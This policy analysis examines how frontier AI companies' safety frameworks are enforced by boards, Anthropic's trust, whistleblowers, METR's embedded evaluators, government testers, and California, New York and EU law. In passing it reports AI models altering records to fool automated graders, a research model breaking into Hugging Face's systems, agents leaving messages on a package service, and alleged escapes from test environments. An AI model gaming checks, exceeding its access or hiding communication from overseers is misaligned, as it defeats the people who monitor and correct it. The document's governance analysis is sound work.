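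The timing is still a problem. Anthropic had little need to change the wording that week unless its security fell short of the old standard, in which case the edit allowed it to release Opus 4 without breaking its policy. The announcement does not show whether security fell short or whether Anthropic removed any actual protection, so the effect on safety is unclear. But employees are well placed to steal the weights, so a change to that part of the standard needed a public explanation.

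OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025, arguing that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and would monitor for violations after release.

An anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that it was reasonable for the company to drop persuasion from its framework, because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly harmful than weapons or hacking. Oren Etzioni, who founded a nonprofit that helps people detect manipulated media, called the decision a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive. Bogen worried that companies might drop risks from their frameworks just as their models came close to posing them.

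That worry had some basis. Coggins and colleagues note that OpenAI had rated its o1 model Medium for persuasion. The old rules barred the release of any model rated one level higher after safeguards. thezvi argued that a framework should track a risk long before it becomes a problem, and that OpenAI's approach could delay action until it was too late.

OpenAI can reasonably use its terms of service against a customer who runs a propaganda campaign, if it can detect the campaign. But those terms do not address a model that manipulates people without any customer asking it to. Dropping the tests also made OpenAI less likely to notice a large increase in persuasive ability before release. This weakened protection, although there is no sign that it led to a disaster. OpenAI later included harmful manipulation in the framework it wrote for regulators, which suggests that the risk was clear enough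 to write rules about.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had a narrower complaint about the same revision, which was that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models given further training). He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but was glad overall that it had updated the document.

### A study of voluntary commitments

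*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring systematically how often companies keep their promises, which individual disputes cannot show. It examines eight pledges that companies began making to the US government in July 2023, two months before the first frontier safety framework. The pledges overlap with the frameworks on subjects including safety testing, protection of model weights and public reporting.

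The researchers turned the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They then looked for evidence in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on about 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Average for all 16 companies | 53% |
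| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| Apple (lowest) | 13% |
| Average for marking or tracing AI-generated images and audio | 92% |
| Average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% |

Wang and colleagues gave eleven companies a score of zero for protecting model weights. They report the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the company scores they describe fit the lower figure. Only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme against insider threats, which gives some context for its later footnote.

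A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, which does not prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight pledges was about publishing information, and some companies may have had good reason to keep their security measures private. Others on the list develop few models of their own and have little to protect.

Some high scores are just as misleading. Most companies received full scores for marking AI-generated images and audio, but half of the 16 companies had no models that produced them. The researchers also gave companies credit for a positive step even when their other conduct conflicted with it. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

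The study therefore measures how well companies document their compliance, and cannot distinguish procedural lapses from dangerous ones. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them, and that companies publish a report within months on what they did. The same reporting would help with frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic did part of this in its 2024 review by listing the rules it had missed, but it chose what to disclose and judged for itself how much each lapse mattered.

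## Who can hold a company to its framework?

The people most likely to know that a company has broken its own framework are the ones who broke it, so someone else must be able to find out and act. The possible overseers differ in what information they can see, whether they can stop a release, and who appoints or pays them.

| Check | What it can see | Can it stop a release? | Who appoints or pays it |
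|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and senior officers | Everything | Yes | The board |
| Board of directors | What executives send, and what it asks for | Yes, by overruling the executives | Shareholders, a parent nonprofit or a trust |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk reports and regular briefings | Only if the case for going ahead leans on competitors' risks | Its trustees choose their successors |
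| Staff | Their own work and, at Anthropic, risk reports with few or no redactions | No | The company |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Internal tools and information | No | Nobody pays METR for the work, but Anthropic grants the access |
| US and UK government testers | Models that companies agree to share | No | Taxpayers |
| California | Published documents, incident reports and summaries of internal risks | No, but it can sue for penalties | Taxpayers |
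| The EU's AI Office | Full frameworks and model reports, and more on request | Yes, within the EU | Taxpayers |

### Executives and boards

Executives see the most of what happens inside a company, but they also have the strongest commercial reasons to release its models. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can only advise them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and decide what the company does next. Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer also proposes changes to the rules, interprets them, approves releases under them and receives complaints about violations. Even an honest officer would find it hard to be impartial about a complaint against a release they had approved.

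The board can overrule the executives. Anthropic's board also approves changes to the policy and receives each risk report along with internal criticisms of it. Without those criticisms, the board would not know what the company's own experts had disputed. However, the board usually gets the report after the executives have approved it, and most of the models the report covers are already in use.

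### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the trust to give some power to people with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's change log, version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026, let the trust request an outside review of any risk report and approve the reviewers. It also required the company to brief the trust regularly.

The trust's power to request a review could matter a great deal now, because Anthropic's November announcement about its research-acceleration threshold left it unclear whether the rule requiring outside review applied. The trust can request a review without waiting for Anthropic to settle that question. But the policy allows such a review to be private, so the public might never see the result.

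The trust has no general veto over releases, and the board only has to consult it about changes to the policy. Mowshowitz found in the company's share-sale filing that the founders hold a special class of share that lets them largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

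In a serious dispute, then, the trust might lose to the executives it was trying to restrain. Employees provide some protection, because the founders depend on them, and those who joined Anthropic for its reputation for caution might refuse to back the founders.

### Staff who report problems

Anthropic promises to share each unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version with everyone who has regular clearance, so many people can compare what the company knows with what it publishes. They can report a suspected breach anonymously, and to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, a board member must be among the available recipients. The board hears about all complaints every quarter, whether or not the company substantiates them.

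Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. If it confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it only "may" tell the public.

California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report catastrophic risks and requires anonymous reporting channels, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester would qualify, but an engineer who happened to notice agents leaving messages on a package service might not.

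### Outside reviewers that the company chooses

Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers to be experts in dangerous-capability tests and in how such tests can mislead. Neither their organisation nor the people doing the review and their managers can have a financial stake in Anthropic. Those people and managers also must not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation.

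In a full review, at least one reviewer sees every section of the risk report, and Anthropic may remove only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Reviewers assess the reasoning and say whether the redactions in the public version are justified. They are not allowed to reveal confidential information, so they can say that a missing passage matters but may be unable to explain why.

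The review is unlikely to affect the decision it examines. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days, so the comments could arrive more than five weeks after the executives approved the report. Anthropic hopes reviews will be finished before the board and the trust consider the report, but does not yet require this.

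About once a year, another outside organisation is supposed to check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. It would probably notice if a test was run late, but it is not meant to judge whether the company was right about the risk.

METR worked on very different terms in three of its 2026 reviews for Anthropic's readers. These were *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and the November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

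| Subject | What METR could examine | What Anthropic could keep from readers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, in the February risk report | The report and some unpublished evidence from other work with Anthropic | Evidence it left out of the report; METR did not assess whether this was appropriate |
| Misalignment, in the August risk report | Only the internal version of the report | Any part of the review, or all of it; Anthropic removed nothing |
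| Research acceleration, August to October | Staff interviews and internal data | Anything not already public; Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed nothing from the review it could have blocked entirely, but removed a great deal from the one based on the deepest access. Reviewers who see more confidential information have more to redact, so a review may have no redactions because its reviewers saw little.

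METR's public disagreement with the February report's case on automated research is good evidence that METR does not simply approve what it reviews. One of its objections was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risks from AI agents used inside those companies. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. A shared study makes it easier to compare companies than separate reviews on different terms.

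### Government testers

NIST, the US standards agency, reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give the centre versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which shows more clearly what the models can do. The UK's AISI has similar access to some models. Both organisations are government-funded, but they depend on the companies for access and cannot block a release.

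In August 2026, the White House finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, which an executive order of 2 June had called for. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at a White House meeting about the framework that week, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the government had no plans to publish the details.

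Keeping some tests secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to pass published tests and an attacker could learn from them. Those reasons do not apply to the basic rules, such as which models the government reviews and what happens if it finds a serious problem. Unless these rules are public, outsiders cannot tell whether a government review is rigorous or just a formality.

### Evaluators inside the company

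Testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) therefore argues that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. Some of the worst dangers may come from using a model inside the company, long before release. The risk also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which evaluators cannot learn from the model alone.

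Apollo is preparing to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the July incident supports it. A tester with access only to finished products would never have seen the research model that did most of the damage, or known that staff had let a test continue after an alert.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools in its offices. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

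In September, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, is not independent enough, and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

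Anthropic's conflict rules cover relatives, partners and housemates but not friends or people who share an office building, so METR could meet them and still be uncomfortably close to Anthropic. However, METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. It has also criticized Anthropic publicly, which suggests that friendship has not silenced it.

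The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor after a bad report. Embedded evaluators can tell the public much more than outsiders could, but a company determined to hide something could stop inviting them. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but such a pledge does not stop a company from replacing a critical evaluator with a friendlier one.

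### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In the EU, the AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable models, and the code of practice gives them a recognised way to comply. The table compares the EU's rules with those of California and New York.

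| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; powers to enforce them since August 2026 |
| Framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Give the AI Office the full version and follow it |
| Use inside the company | The framework must cover it, and the state receives summaries of the risk | Much as in California | The code covers risks throughout a model's life, including before release |
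| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Changes to the framework | Publish material changes with reasons within 30 days | Much as in California | Send updates to the AI Office within five business days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

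Only the EU's rules clearly allow a regulator to take a model off the market. The European Commission, which runs the AI Office, can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it within the EU. SB 53 gives California no such power. Neither California nor the EU is known to have penalised a company for breaking its own framework. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged escapes from test environments may show how far state law reaches. States can also sue under older laws, such as those against unfair business practices.

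California's penalty is very small for the largest companies. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the company earns $1 million in about eight minutes:

$16.8 billion ÷ (92 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes) ≈ $127,000 a minute

Suppose a company could gain $50 million (an invented figure) by skipping a promised test and releasing a model early. A single California penalty would not deter it, even if the state were certain to find out. If the company's revenue were $16.8 billion a quarter, the EU's maximum fine would be about $2 billion, enough to outweigh the gain if the chance of paying it were above 2.5%. Actual fines could be lower than these maximums, though a court might count several violations. Bad publicity, or a lawsuit from shareholders who felt misled, could also cost a company far more than California's fine.

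The incident rules have a more immediate gap. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state decided the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or actual catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke the deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

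The fourth comes closest, since the models altered records to fool automated graders during a test of hacking, not deception. But whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe is debatable. The law is meant to reveal dangerous behaviour, but it therefore did not require a report on the incident that led OpenAI to pause some of its training. The EU's code is broader here because it treats serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable even if nobody is hurt.

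OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's head of global affairs, describes the proposal. If a developer's model broke into another organisation's protected systems during training or testing and gained material access to them, the developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing. This would have helped Hugging Face, which had to discover the intrusion for itself.

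In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047. According to an article in Lawfare, it would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. SB 53 has no systematic way to verify that companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

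### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own policy, and the company says it includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest harm it covers | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident |
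| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Use inside the company | Safeguards for some High models and all Critical ones | Covered "in some cases", for risks from models that get round oversight |
| Highest level of danger | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release unless safeguards bring the risk to an acceptable level |

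The legal document covers more kinds of harm than the Preparedness Framework, and much smaller disasters. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion, for example, would count under the legal document but not under the framework. Similarly, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerns the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and Anthropic deals with the lower legal thresholds in separate documents.

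The legal document, which California can enforce, requires less of OpenAI than the company's own policy does. For cyberattacks, its highest tier is worded almost the same as the policy's Critical threshold, but it does not explicitly require OpenAI to halt development when a model reaches that tier. If OpenAI had kept training Astra after rating it Critical, without specifying adequate safeguards, it would have broken its own policy, but it is much less clear that it would have broken the legal document.

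OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also omits the rule at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, which requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI published the framework three months after the Midas Project complained of a breach of SB 53. It had sensible reasons to write a separate document, since the laws use different definitions from its own. But as a result, breaking some of its strictest promises may no longer violate SB 53.

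### Firmer promises or vaguer ones?

Before these laws, a company that broke its framework risked little more than its reputation. Now California can take it to court. The law also makes it harder to weaken a promise quietly. If a company made a material change to its legally required framework today, like Anthropic's unexplained edit about insiders in May 2025, it would have to publish a justification. AEI's report argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

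A company could protect itself by promising less. If the testing deadline that Anthropic missed by three days in 2024 had been in a framework under SB 53, the delay could have exposed the company to a penalty of up to $1 million. A company that had promised only to test "regularly" would not have faced that risk, even though its promise would have been less useful.

OpenAI's legal framework offers some evidence of this, since its firmest commitments are mostly those for which regulators set a number. OpenAI promises to assess the document at least every 12 months, publish the reasons for material changes within 30 days, and decide every six months whether to update the reports it prepares under EU rules. Where SB 53 only requires a company to describe its approach, OpenAI often leaves itself a choice. For instance, the law requires companies to describe how they use outsiders to assess risk,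 and OpenAI says that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", a promise it could keep without consulting anyone.

This does not prove that the law made OpenAI vaguer, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is vague in places too. But it suggests that a legislature could make frameworks more specific by requiring each one to name the tests, the score or finding that triggers action, the action itself and the person responsible, while letting the company choose them. A company could still set a weak threshold, but critics could see that it was weak and the state could tell when the company had crossed it.

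California still has to decide how much detail to demand. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats this as one of the main choices in putting SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a way to let companies design their own precautions while giving governments the means to check them, and concludes that California needs more organisations able to evaluate AI and better information about serious incidents.

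Independent experts will be hard to find. Since working on the Carnegie report, one author has joined Anthropic and another has joined the California emergency agency that receives incident reports under SB 53. One adviser to the report now works for OpenAI. None of this is improper, but it shows how few people have the relevant expertise and how easily they move between the companies and the institutions meant to check them.

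### Federal proposals

No federal law yet requires AI developers to have a safety framework. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, but CSIS sees a consensus forming in the states around laws that make companies publish and implement a framework. OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar rules that Congress can later turn into a national standard.

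By the autumn of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted Congress to go further. Lehane called in September for mandatory rules based on what models can do, with common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. The rules would apply only to the few well-funded companies building the most capable systems. He acknowledged that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". The law Amodei outlined in November would require embedded evaluators.

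Either plan could fix the main weakness of outside review, because a company could not withdraw access that the law required. Who chooses and pays the assessors would matter just as much, because assessors chosen and paid by the company they review would have a reason to be lenient. In September, OpenAI endorsed two California bills that deal with part of this problem. SB 813 would create a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set registration and independence requirements for AI auditors.

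The companies' support is useful, but they are also helping to design their own supervision. Lehane wrote that governments should agree on when development should slow or stop, but he did not name an authority that could order a company to do either.
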